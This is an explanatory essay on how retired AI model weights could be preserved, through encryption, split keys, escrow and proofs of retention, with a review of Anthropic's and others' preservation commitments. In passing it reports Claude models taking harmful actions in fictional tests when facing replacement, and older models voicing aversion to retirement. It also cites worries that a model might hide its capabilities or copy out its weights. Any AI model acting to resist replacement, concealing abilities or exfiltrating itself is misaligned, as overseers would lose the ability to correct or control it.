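# Keeping the weights of retired AI models safe: escrow, split keys and storage in several countries

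## What has to be kept, and how custody can fail

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. A large language model is essentially a very long list of these numbers plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Anyone who has the weights, the program and enough computers can run the model without asking the company that trained it. When a developer retires a model, it stops offering the model for general use, but the weights can survive for as long as somebody looks after them.

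A retired model could therefore serve as a reserve, meaning a preserved copy of the weights, and whatever else is needed to run them, kept for use after a later emergency. The emergency might be a government or company capturing the models everyone else depends on. The depositor is the party that places the weights in custody, usually the developer. A custodian is anyone who then holds the weights, an encrypted copy or part of the key. Nobody appears to have built such a reserve yet. The nearest precedents are software escrow, cryptographic keys split between several people, and archives and state assets held abroad.

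### The file and the cost of storing it

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, each parameter takes two bytes:

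1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.1 terabytes (TB).

The chip maker NVIDIA lists the BF16 version of its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra at 1,121 gigabytes (GB), close to the 1,100 GB the rule predicts. Some models are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would come to 5.6 TB in the same format.

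The files that people download are often smaller because developers round the numbers to shorter formats, which is called quantisation. The official 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up just over 1 TB and the 4-bit version about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Rounding loses information, so nobody can recover the larger file exactly from the smaller one. It can also make the model perform worse. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running Mistral's previous large model, reports that the 4-bit version performed worse on inputs above about 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A depositor would do best to hand over the most precise version it has, along with the version its users knew if that was different.

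Storage is cheap. Amazon's storage charge depends on a file's size, how long it is kept and the class of storage, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the price page for its cloud storage service. At Amazon's list prices for its US East region in September 2026, ordinary storage cost $0.023 per gigabyte per month, so 2.1 TB would cost about $48 a month, or $580 a year. The slowest archive class cost $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $25 a year for the same files, plus about $5 for a bulk retrieval, which typically takes up to two days. Ten copies in ordinary storage would cost less than $6,000 a year. By comparison, RAND (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

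### What it takes to run a preserved model

The computers needed to run a model cost far more than storage. To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs). A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors has 1,440 GB of that memory, and its price varies a lot between sellers. Exxact quotes $335,087.50, Wccftech's *NVIDIA “Blackwell” DGX B200 Listed* reports one on sale for $515,410, and ViperaTech's *Supermicro 10U NVIDIA HGX B200 AI GPU Server (SYS-A21GE-NBRT-G1)* lists one at $792,000. The 2.1 TB version of the model would need two of these servers, at roughly $670,000 to $1.6 million before electricity and staff. The cheapest pair costs as much as a thousand years of ordinary storage for one copy.

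Smaller formats reduce the hardware needed. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the 8-bit file fits on one server and the 4-bit file needs four B200 or B300 processors. Spider's Web reports that staff at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. They must have used a more heavily compressed version, since the official 4-bit file would not fit. This setup might be enough for a few investigators, but a reserve for a whole parliament or civil service would need more hardware. NVIDIA's coming rack-sized systems are priced at up to $8.8 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

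Custodians can rent computing power when they need it instead of buying hardware in advance. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But in an emergency that calls for the reserve, the large cloud companies may answer to the wrong people, so at least some custodians should probably have their own machines.

The weights and the machines are still not sufficient. Several smaller things have to survive alongside them:

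- The architecture code, which specifies how the numbers fit together and in what order the computer uses them. RAND treats the architecture as one of only two things a thief would need besides the weights (the other is computing power), and notes that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. A custodian should not have to rely on that.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments that the model learned to read. A wrong tokenizer setting need not produce an error message. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that leaving out three settings causes "silent tokenization differences" that make the output worse.
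- The configuration files. Here the failure is at least a visible one. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4*, a page accompanying a compressed version of another Mistral model, traces one loading error to a single missing configuration file, and adds that the relevant loading code changed several times in 2026.
- The serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, in a version that works with the rest. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* specifies minimum versions of both the serving program and the tokenizer library.
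- Documentation, including the commands and settings that the developer's own engineers used, and a set of test questions with the answers the model gave while it was in service.
- Suitable chips, or software that lets other chips stand in for them. NVIDIA's older Hopper processors have no native support for 4-bit arithmetic, so NVIDIA's 4-bit file runs on them by a different method.

Ordinary installation instructions also depend on an internet connection. The commands that Red Hat publishes for Mistral Large 3 use an access token for Hugging Face and leave the software in online mode. That works for a business customer in 2026, but a custodian in 2040 may find the platform, the account and the download links all gone, so the deposit has to include complete copies of everything those commands would fetch. The only convincing check is a test restore, in which custodians recover the deposit,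 run the model on a machine with no network connection and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

### Why keep a reserve out of the developer's hands

A developer can keep its own old models, and for many purposes that is enough. The argument for keeping a reserve beyond the reach of both the developer and its home government is that one of them might misuse the models. A company can retrain a model or change its standing instructions overnight, and users see only the answers. If the company's leaders, or a government with power over them, altered the models in use to serve their own ends, courts, journalists, opposition parties and other governments could be relying on a compromised tool with no easy way to prove it. An untouched earlier copy would give them a working system and something to compare the current model with, but only if the party they are worried about could not delete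 it or refuse access.

One objection is that open-weight models already serve this purpose. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone has been able to download the model since 29 October 2026, and no government can recall every copy. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. This seems right as far as it goes. A closed reserve is worth the trouble only if publishing the weights would give everyone a dangerous capability, and if either the developer's unpublished models are substantially more capable than the public ones or the aim is to check a particular closed model against its own past.

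The harder problem is that stored models become outdated. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives a launch date of 2 December 2025 and a deprecation date of 31 October 2026, less than eleven months later. People who have downloaded the weights can keep running them after deprecation, but they are then using a model from the previous year. A reserve several years old could face opponents with far better systems. It should keep more of its value as a record of how a model behaved before anyone tampered with it than as a working tool.

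### Leak, loss and surrender

Custody of a closed model can fail through a leak, a loss or a surrender. In a leak, people who should not have the weights obtain them. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In a loss, nobody can recover the weights, for example because a foundation holds an intact encrypted copy but the only person who knew the password has died. In a surrender, the custodian hands the weights to someone not entitled to them, for example when police arrive at a data centre with an order and the operator gives them the disks. Even if the order is valid under local law, this is a surrender if the terms of the deposit gave the police no right to the model.

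Precautions against one failure tend to make another more likely. If *n* unencrypted copies are kept in separate places, and each has a yearly probability *p* of being destroyed and *q* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy in the same year is *pⁿ*, which shrinks very fast as *n* grows. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises with every copy. The table uses invented rates of 5% for destruction and 1% for leaks, and assumes that custodians replace destroyed copies at the end of each year if any copy survives.

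| Copies | Chance of total loss within 30 years | Chance of a leak within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 78% |

Nobody knows the real rates, and real copies are not independent, since five copies held by one cloud company can all be lost in one billing dispute. But the asymmetry between destruction and leaks does not depend on the exact numbers. Custodians can replace a destroyed copy as long as another exists, but nobody can undo a leak, so the risk of leaks accumulates over the decades.

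The risk that a custodian will be forced to surrender its copy complicates the choice further. If all the copies are in one country, its government can seize them all. Spreading unencrypted copies across five countries lets any of the five governments obtain the model by pressuring one custodian. A custodian could promise to destroy its copy rather than surrender it, but then a threat would be enough to cause a loss, which makes it easy for someone who only wants the reserve gone.

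### Encrypting the file once and guarding the key

Envelope encryption, a standard technique in data storage, relieves much of this tension by separating the bulky file from the secret that makes it readable. For a model reserve it would work roughly like this:

1. The depositor gathers the weights, code, tokenizer, configuration and documentation into one bundle and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the bundle.
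2. A random number generator produces the data key, a string of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try.
3. The depositor encrypts the whole bundle with the data key, once. The result is about as large as the original and, to anyone without the key, looks like random noise.
4. The depositor encrypts the data key itself with a second key that belongs to a custodian. This small package is the "envelope".
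5. Copies of the encrypted bundle go to as many hosts as the depositor likes, each with a fingerprint of the encrypted version, so that hosts can check their copies for damage without being able to read them.
6. The depositor erases the unprotected data key and the working files from the machine that did the encryption.

To recover the model, the custodian opens the envelope, uses the data key to decrypt any surviving copy of the bundle, checks the fingerprint and starts the model. The recovery instructions have to stay outside the encrypted bundle, a requirement that would be easy to overlook.

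A thief who steals the encrypted copy now has 2.1 TB of noise, and a host who receives a seizure order has nothing readable to surrender. Extra copies still protect against loss, at $580 a year or less each, and hardly add to the risk of a leak. Changing custodians is easy too, because the depositor only has to put the 32-byte key in a new envelope and can leave the large file alone. (A former custodian who kept a copy of the data key can still use it, though, and nobody can recall encrypted copies that have already spread.)

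Once the weights are encrypted, the difficulty is keeping the key safe. A single copy is easy to lose, but giving several people complete copies lets each of them leak or surrender the model. Designers therefore often split the key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to use it. RAND observes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent, but a data key is some 65 billion times smaller than the file it protects. It fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters, and a guard watching for large data transfers would not notice it leaving.

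Encryption also hides mistakes and fraud. A host cannot tell an encrypted model from an encrypted file of zeros, so somebody other than the depositor has to inspect the bundle before the depositor encrypts it, or attend a test restore afterwards.

Sealing a copy does not stop a thief from taking the original weights from the developer's servers, or a government from ordering the developer to produce them. It does protect against the developer deleting the original, but the sealed copy may then be the only one left, and losing its key would mean losing the model.

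## Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models, and what other developers have said

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of its retired models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, set out in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), covers all the models the company has released to the public and, from then on, all those it puts to significant internal use. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to store the transcripts with the weights.

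The wording appears to cover models as old as Claude 1, which the company withdrew a year before making the promise. It leaves out abandoned training runs and the intermediate versions of a model that existed before its release, which an investigator might want to work out when somebody tampered with it. It also mentions only weights. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2026), in *Model weight preservation*, assumes that such promises include the architecture and the code that runs the model. That is the sensible reading, but Anthropic hasn't said so explicitly.

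Anthropic gives four reasons for its promise. Some users prefer an old model to its successors. Researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions when testers left them no other recourse, and the company hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely. Finally, models might have preferences or experiences that deserve moral weight, a reason Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

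These reasons require only that Anthropic keep the files and remain willing to use them well. None of them concerns a government or company capturing the models that everyone uses. A reserve against that would have to survive even if Anthropic changed its mind or its management.

Anthropic restated the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character it wants its models to have. Unlike the 2025 announcement, the constitution makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights (a later section deals with what a court or government can order). The legal duty is only an example, so there could be other exceptions, which Anthropic would presumably judge for itself. The constitution also extends the promise to cover what happens if Anthropic ceases to exist, but only as an intention to "try to find a way" of preserving the weights,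 with no named successor or money set aside.

### Retirements since the promise

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access. When interviewers asked the model about its preferences, its answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a weekly newsletter. Anthropic does not promise the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that retired models are normally withdrawn from public use and their weights kept internally.

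Anthropic still offers Opus 3 to subscribers, and each reply they receive is some evidence that the weights survive and that Anthropic can still run them. Storage alone would not provide this evidence, and the public has nothing comparable for Claude 1.

Anthropic's public list, *Model deprecations*, shows 16 model versions retired by the end of April 2026. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed in June, and in September Anthropic told developers it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, about 14 months after its release. A November 2026 version of the list still includes the promise to preserve retired models and the hope of making them public again. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but even if each of the first 16 were as large as the 2.1 TB file priced earlier, keeping one copy of each in ordinary cloud storage would cost about $9,300 a year. The company's description of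 the promise as a small, low-cost step therefore seems accurate.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject is a farewell post to GPT-4. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* (2025) quotes the post, dated 1 May 2025, in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future". The post covers only GPT-4, and in it Altman doesn't specify how long OpenAI will keep the drive, which historians will get it or when. He may well be sincere, but without those details it would be hard to hold anyone to the statement.

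OpenAI has been less forthcoming about GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users were most attached to. The company removed it from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025 and restored it after protests, so it plainly still had the weights then. It withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told users that the models retired in that round would remain available through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. This notice is only about access to the models. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer called Lify asked whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of a model like GPT-4o after retirement, and requested a published policy. No answer from OpenAI appears under the post.

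Google's terms also describe access to a model. *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that Google uses "deprecation" for the announcement and "shutdown" for the moment when requests to the model stop working. A developer could shut a model down in this sense and either keep the file or delete it. The article says that retirement is almost never deletion, which seems plausible because storage is cheap, but the claim is based on what happens to the services and not on any inspection of the files.

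Meta's Llama models are in a different position because Meta published their weights and can no longer recall them. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done the same with many of their models. Any company that keeps a model closed, including Meta, is still responsible for preserving it.

Shortly after the announcement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. He follows the companies closely, but his remark is a year old, and xAI and other developers may have policies they don't advertise.

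### What the promise leaves open

Anthropic has not said publicly, in either version of its promise, how many copies it keeps or where. One copy on one drive would satisfy the wording. Anthropic says customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, among others, so the weights are presumably also stored in some form in those companies' data centres. If these copies are kept after a model is retired, the weights are less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. If the cloud companies erase them, fewer copies remain at about the time the public loses access to the model.

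The promise also doesn't specify who inside the company can read or delete an archived model, or how many people have to agree. In an ordinary computer system, one administrator with enough privileges can do both alone. Anthropic may well have strict internal rules, since a model's weights are valuable trade secrets while it is in service, but future management could change those rules without telling anyone.

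Tying the promise to the lifetime of the company causes problems when ownership changes. If a buyer acquires Anthropic's shares, the company still exists and the promise still stands on paper, but the buyer now appoints the people who interpret it. If the buyer instead purchases the models and leaves the company behind as a shell, the company might still formally exist but have no weights to preserve. In a bankruptcy, the person winding up the business would normally owe duties to its creditors, who would want the most valuable assets sold. A public statement of intent would probably not bind the purchaser unless somebody had turned it into a contract or a condition of the sale. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could practically commit to having others take over the weights in that event and hold them until it is safe to release them. Anthropic's later pledge to try goes some way towards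 this, but an arrangement with a successor has to exist before the crisis, because a company that is running out of money is in a poor position to set one up.

No outsider can check any of this. If Anthropic deleted a retired model, deliberately or by accident, the public could not find out unless an employee spoke up.

### Whether a developer should be free to delete a dangerous model

Anthropic's announcement lists the downsides of retiring models but doesn't discuss the risks of keeping them. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström argues that those risks are serious enough that the company should not have made the promise. He considers the tests that developers run before release weak, because a capable model may hide what it can do and users have often discovered new abilities months after a launch. A model already in service could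 therefore turn out to be extremely dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and the company would have to be able to shut it down fast. If it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or a related one might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic ought to break its promise in a severe enough case, and he objects to the promise because he finds such a case plausible.

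He also rejects preserving weights as a way to give models less reason to resist shutdown. He argues that if a company adopts a policy because the alternative might provoke its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should not have built and deployed that AI.

A reader of Häggström's essay proposed keeping the dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, where researchers could study what had gone wrong, and deleting it on a fixed date. This would address Häggström's worries about escape and theft fairly well, since a model on a disconnected drive can't copy itself anywhere and a thief would have to get into the building. But the dangerous file would still exist for some years, and somebody would have to resist extending the date.

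Saad finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". He doubts that anyone would believe an absolute promise, and expects one with exceptions for safety to be more credible. This is his response to the argument that an absolute promise would put humans in a better position to bargain with misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with those of the people in charge. Claude's constitution has an exception for extreme cases that could serve this purpose, although the only example it gives is a legal duty.

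The objection is harder to accommodate for an emergency reserve, because a captured developer, or the government that captured it, would also cite safety when it wanted to get rid of an inconvenient copy. Outsiders might not be able to tell a real danger from a pretext. The power to delete a reserve therefore needs about as much protection as the power to open it. Deletion is technically simple if the weights are encrypted, since destroying every copy of the data key makes every encrypted copy of the model useless, wherever it is. Deciding who may order this is harder. If the developer can order it alone, the reserve fails when the developer is captured, which is the situation it exists for. But if the developer has no say, custodians who don't understand the model may keep something that its makers know to be lethal. A reasonable compromise would let the developer raise the alarm but require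 several independent custodians to agree before anyone destroys the key.

Some models, such as those that can design a pathogen, probably shouldn't enter a reserve. A court or parliament that needs a trustworthy assistant in an emergency doesn't need that ability, and a somewhat less capable model could do most of the same work.

### Whether storage alone does enough

Other critics accept that Anthropic should keep the weights but question how much good this does. Saad welcomes the promise as a precedent, because it is one of the few things an AI company has done partly out of concern for its models' interests, and he generally favors avoiding irreversible steps. He is much less sure that storage benefits the models themselves. He argues that if someone preserved his DNA and later used it to create people with his genes, he would not survive as one of them, however well their lives went.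 Similarly, whatever might matter morally about an AI system could belong to a particular machine running the model, or to a particular conversation, and storing the weights may not keep either going.

Saad concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since weights encode a model's psychology and DNA does not encode a person's. He answers that a perfect double in a distant galaxy, with the same genes and the same mind, wouldn't help him survive either. He leaves open the possibility that one copy survives through the copies made from it, and suggests preserving the original hardware along with the weights as a cheap way to cover more of the philosophical possibilities.

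Anima Labs, a small research group that studies language models, objects to retirement itself. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that it is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options while people are still very uncertain about what models are. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the same group, reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to their own retirement, and newer ones less. Such answers are hard to interpret, and Anthropic itself warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's responses. Storing the weights partly answers the complaint about irreversibility, because the company can bring the model back.

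One can argue for a reserve without settling any of this. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes as a dissenter, dismisses talk of model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving the weights.

Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic should find practical ways to keep its major old models accessible, even if access is slow and expensive, as an act of goodwill and because research depends on it. He acknowledges that engineers would have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and that the company would have to either reserve computers for a model few people use or start it up afresh for each request. He rejects the popular suggestion that Anthropic publish the weights, because that would give away trade secrets and might expose the models to abuse.

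A reserve needs to allow some access, but this could be much more limited than the public access Mowshowitz wants. Running the model once a year for a few vetted researchers would keep the instructions current and test whether it can still be restored, at a small fraction of the cost of a public service.

### Proving that the file still exists

A proposal known as proof of retention addresses the difficulty that nobody outside the company can check the promise. The developer would publish, at regular intervals, a short mathematical proof that it still holds a particular file, without showing the file to anyone. The underlying technique is a proof of retrievability, which the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced in 2007 with remote file storage in mind. A simple version would work like this:

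1. The developer cuts the archived file into small blocks of, say, 4,000 bytes. A file of 2.1 TB gives 525 million of them.
2. It computes a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash, of each block. It then hashes these numbers in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single 32-byte number remains. The developer registers this number in public as the fingerprint of the whole file.
3. At each check, a source of random numbers that the developer doesn't control picks a few hundred blocks. The developer must not be able to predict the choice, or it could keep those blocks and delete the rest.
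4. The developer returns the chosen blocks, each with the 29 intermediate hashes that link it to the fingerprint.
5. Anyone can repeat the hashing. If the result matches the registered fingerprint, the developer must have had the blocks, because inventing others that fit is beyond any existing computer.

For 460 blocks, the answer is about 2.3 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the file. This simple version reveals the blocks it returns. More elaborate schemes avoid that by combining the chosen blocks into one short value and masking it. The developer could also run the checks on an encrypted copy, but then it would still pass them after losing the key.

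A few hundred blocks are enough because of the way small chances multiply. If 1% of the blocks are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a block that survives. The chance that 460 checks all do so is

0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098,

so the check catches the damage with a probability of about 99%. Two rounds in a row would both miss it about once in 10,000 times. The size of the file has practically no effect on the result, which makes the method attractive for something as large as a model.

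Smaller losses are harder to find. With 0.1% of the blocks missing, the same confidence takes about 4,600 checks, and one missing block among 525 million would almost certainly go undetected. Proofs of retrievability deal with this by adding error-correcting data to the file before the developer computes the fingerprint. In principle, a little over 1% of extra data lets the developer rebuild the complete file from any 99% of the blocks, so the developer can repair the small losses that the checks are likely to miss.

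Supporters of proof of retention argue that it is strictly safer than escrow, in which an outside party holds a copy, because it creates no new copy that could leak. This is a real advantage over giving an escrow agent a readable copy. At the invented leak rate of 1% per copy per year used earlier, a second readable copy raises the chance of a leak within 30 years from 26% to 45%. The advantage is much smaller if the agent holds only an encrypted copy and other people hold the key.

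The claim is wrong about loss and surrender. If a fire destroys the developer's only copy, the next proof will fail and the public will learn that the model is gone, but nobody can bring it back. If the wrong people control the developer, they can refuse access to the model or give it to anyone they like while still posting valid proofs. They can also delete it and accept the bad publicity. The method does prevent a developer from deleting a model secretly, and that alone would probably make an ordinary company more careful with its archive.

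As with an encrypted deposit, the file could also be two terabytes of zeros and still pass every check for decades. An independent auditor therefore has to run it at the start and compare its answers with those of the model in public use. The proposal's supporters accept this, and suggest that the outside evaluators who test models for safety could do it without taking a copy. Registering the fingerprint on the day a model launches would help, because the developer would then have to plan any substitution when it had little reason to want one.

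A valid proof also doesn't show how many copies exist. A developer that claims to have ten can answer the challenges for all of them using just one. Separate hosts, each answering for a copy encrypted under its own key, would be more convincing, though this already involves parties outside the developer. The technique works just as well for outside custodians, who can answer random challenges about the copies they hold. A fingerprint registered while the model was still in service would let anyone confirm years later that the file released from custody is the one that was deposited.

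## Software escrow: a third party holds the code

Companies that rely on somebody else's software have faced a similar problem for decades, and they usually solve it with software escrow. The supplier deposits a copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who hands it to the customer only if an agreed release condition occurs, such as the supplier going out of business. For a retired model, escrow would turn a promise such as Anthropic's into a contract and put one copy where the developer couldn't delete it on its own.

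Programmers write and correct software as source code. Customers normally receive only the object code, a translation that a computer can run but people can hardly modify, so they depend on the supplier for every repair. Escrow exists because of this dependence. *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2004), which the American escrow company EscrowTech has put on its website, dates the practice to the 1970s.

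Weights fit this division only loosely. Like object code, they are ready to run, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. The closest equivalent to source code would be the training data and training software. Customers of a closed model have neither of these, nor the weights themselves. A reserve needs only the weights and the supporting files described earlier, because its purpose is to run the old model, not to develop it further.

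### One deposit from signature to release

Suppose a hospital licenses a program for ordering medicines from a small supplier, and both sign an agreement with an escrow agent. Under the standard agreements of NCC, a large British agent, the supplier has 30 days to deposit the code, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The source code alone would be of limited use. The Computer & Internet Lawyer recommends adding the instructions for turning it into a working program, the configuration details, the programmers' own notes and any special tools. The supplier can list tools that are on general sale instead of depositing them, though they may be hard to find years later. *Investing in business continuity* (2000), an article from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, suggests including the names and contact details of the people who wrote the program. Deposits often lack components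 from other companies. A supplier that bought in a spell checker, for example, may have neither the source code for it nor the right to deposit that code.

The deposit has to be updated when the program changes. Suppliers would rather send updates on request, perhaps no more than once a year, while customers want every new version deposited automatically. The Computer & Internet Lawyer says that suppliers may neglect updates and that the customer is expected to notice. If the agent sends a notice after each deposit, a hospital that has installed version 5 but received no notice for it knows that the agent still holds version 4. A retired model mostly avoids this problem because it no longer changes. The disks holding it still deteriorate, and SCL advises replacing the deposited copy periodically even when nothing has changed.

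The usual release conditions are the supplier's insolvency, the end of support and an uncorrected breach of the maintenance contract. VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of a purchasing manual for Virginia state agencies, suggests broader conditions, including a failure to perform any obligation under the agreement.

If the supplier stops fixing faults, a sample clause in The Computer & Internet Lawyer requires the hospital to describe the breach in writing. The supplier then has two weeks to fix it, plus up to two months more if it is working diligently on a repair. If the fault remains, the hospital asks the agent for the deposit. Under the most common procedure, the agent notifies the supplier and gives it time to object, say two weeks, before releasing anything. The hospital would therefore wait at least four weeks from its first complaint, or about three months if the supplier uses all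 the extra time. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until a court or arbitrator decides.

Suppliers usually don't object to a release. According to the article, this is presumably because the customer is right or because nobody is left at the company to care. Customers who need the material quickly may negotiate an immediate release. The supplier can then challenge it only afterwards, by asking a court or arbitrator to order the material back into escrow. Suppliers worry, with some reason, that a customer could obtain the source code on a mistaken claim. A possible compromise is a shorter waiting period with fast arbitration.

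The hospital also needs permission to use what it receives. A typical licence would let it correct the program and run the corrected version, but not publish the code. The licence should also let it hire outside programmers, possibly including the supplier's former staff, and share the cost with other customers in the same position. For a model reserve, the licence would specify whether a parliament could only question the old model or also retrain it, and whether it could give another country's investigators access.

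### How an agent checks a deposit

A missing file may go unnoticed for years, until someone needs the deposit, so escrow agents sell several levels of verification. Pinsent Masons describes a range from a basic inventory to a full compilation of the source code into a working program at the customer's own site. The most thorough checks can cost much more than the escrow itself. The levels translate to a model roughly as follows.

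| Check | Problems it finds | Problems it can miss in a model deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the files with an inventory, open them and scan for viruses | Missing or damaged files, absent passwords | A file with the right name and size that contains a different model |
| Watch the supplier's staff prepare the deposit | Forgotten tools, steps that nobody wrote down | Errors that appear only when someone else follows the instructions |
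| Rebuild the program, or load the model, on a separate machine | Missing components, instructions that don't work | A model that loads properly but is the wrong version |
| Run it on a test plan and compare it with the version in use | Substitution, wrong settings | Differences in behaviour that the test questions don't bring out |

VITA recommends rebuilding the program, testing it and confirming that people can use it once installed. A model reserve should probably do the same, because the cheaper checks are weakest against deliberate substitution. An agent could rent the servers for a few days, but the readable weights would then be in a cloud company's data centre. Testing on the developer's machines avoids that, and The Computer & Internet Lawyer accepts the supplier's premises as a place for verification. The inspector would have to record the fingerprint of the tested file and check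 that the sealed deposit came from that file.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy is a standard condition for releasing the code, but it can also disrupt the contract that sets the condition. In the United States, a bankrupt company or its trustee can "reject" contracts under which both sides still have duties to perform. In 1985, in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a licence for a metal-coating process, and held that the licensee lost the right to use the process. The case didn't involve an escrow, but the same reasoning could have left a software customer holding source code it had no right to use.

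Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. A licensee whose licence has been rejected now has a choice. It can treat the licence as over and claim damages, or it can keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the contract's term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying the agreed royalties and can't make the bankrupt company provide maintenance or updates. The section also covers agreements "supplementary" to the licence, which is why The Computer & Internet Lawyer advises the parties to use that word in the escrow agreement. On the licensee's written request the trustee must hand over whatever the contract promised, and must not interfere with a right to get it from somebody else, such as an escrow agent. (In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the *Lubrizol* reasoning in a trademark case, *Mission Product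 v. Tempnology*, and treated rejection as a breach that leaves the licensee's rights in place.)

The article recommends granting the licence when the parties sign, even though the customer can't use it until a release, because section 365(n) preserves only rights that existed before the bankruptcy. It also recommends that the agent own the physical disks, so that the trustee can't claim them as the supplier's property. Tying release to an actual failure of support is safer than tying it to the bankruptcy filing alone, since US law restricts clauses that change a contract merely because one side has become insolvent.

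A court or parliament that might need a model in an emergency would not normally be a licensee. To be protected by section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, it would need a licence from the developer now, usable only after the weights are released from escrow. Closed weights would probably qualify as trade secrets, which count as intellectual property under the Code, although it is less clear whether copyright protects them. Section 365(n) applies only in US bankruptcies, and it does not help if a solvent developer refuses to cooperate.

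### A compulsory scheme for domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, imposes escrow on a whole industry, whereas customers have to negotiate commercial escrow one contract at a time. A registry runs all the addresses with a particular ending, such as .wed, and keeps the database of who holds which name. If that database disappeared, it would be hard to establish who was entitled to each name. Something similar had happened when RegisterFly, a company that sold names to the public, collapsed. According to ICANNWiki's *Data Escrow*, thousands of customers lost their names or waited months to get them back, and ICANN then began to enforce escrow more strictly for such companies.

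For registries the rules are now very detailed. Those that ICANN (2026) set out in its agreement with the American company VeriSign for the ending .web work like this:

1. The registry sends its escrow agent a complete copy of the database every Sunday. On the other six days it can send just the changes.
2. It encrypts each deposit so that only the agent can open it, and adds a digital signature that shows where the file came from.
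3. Within 24 hours the agent decrypts the deposit, checks its format and completeness, and reports the result to ICANN.
4. If a deposit is missing or faulty and the registry doesn't put it right after a warning, ICANN can demand everything the agent holds. For a missing report, this takes at least 12 days from the date when the deposit was due.
5. ICANN can also demand the deposits if the registry goes bankrupt, stops operating normally or loses its contract. The agent then has 24 hours to deliver them.

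The registry has no waiting period in which to object to the agent. It can't choose a friendly agent, because ICANN can veto any candidate at its sole discretion. If the registry stops paying, the agent has to tell ICANN, which can pay the bill itself. These terms are much better for the beneficiary than the hospital's, and ICANN can insist on them because a registry can't operate without its agreement.

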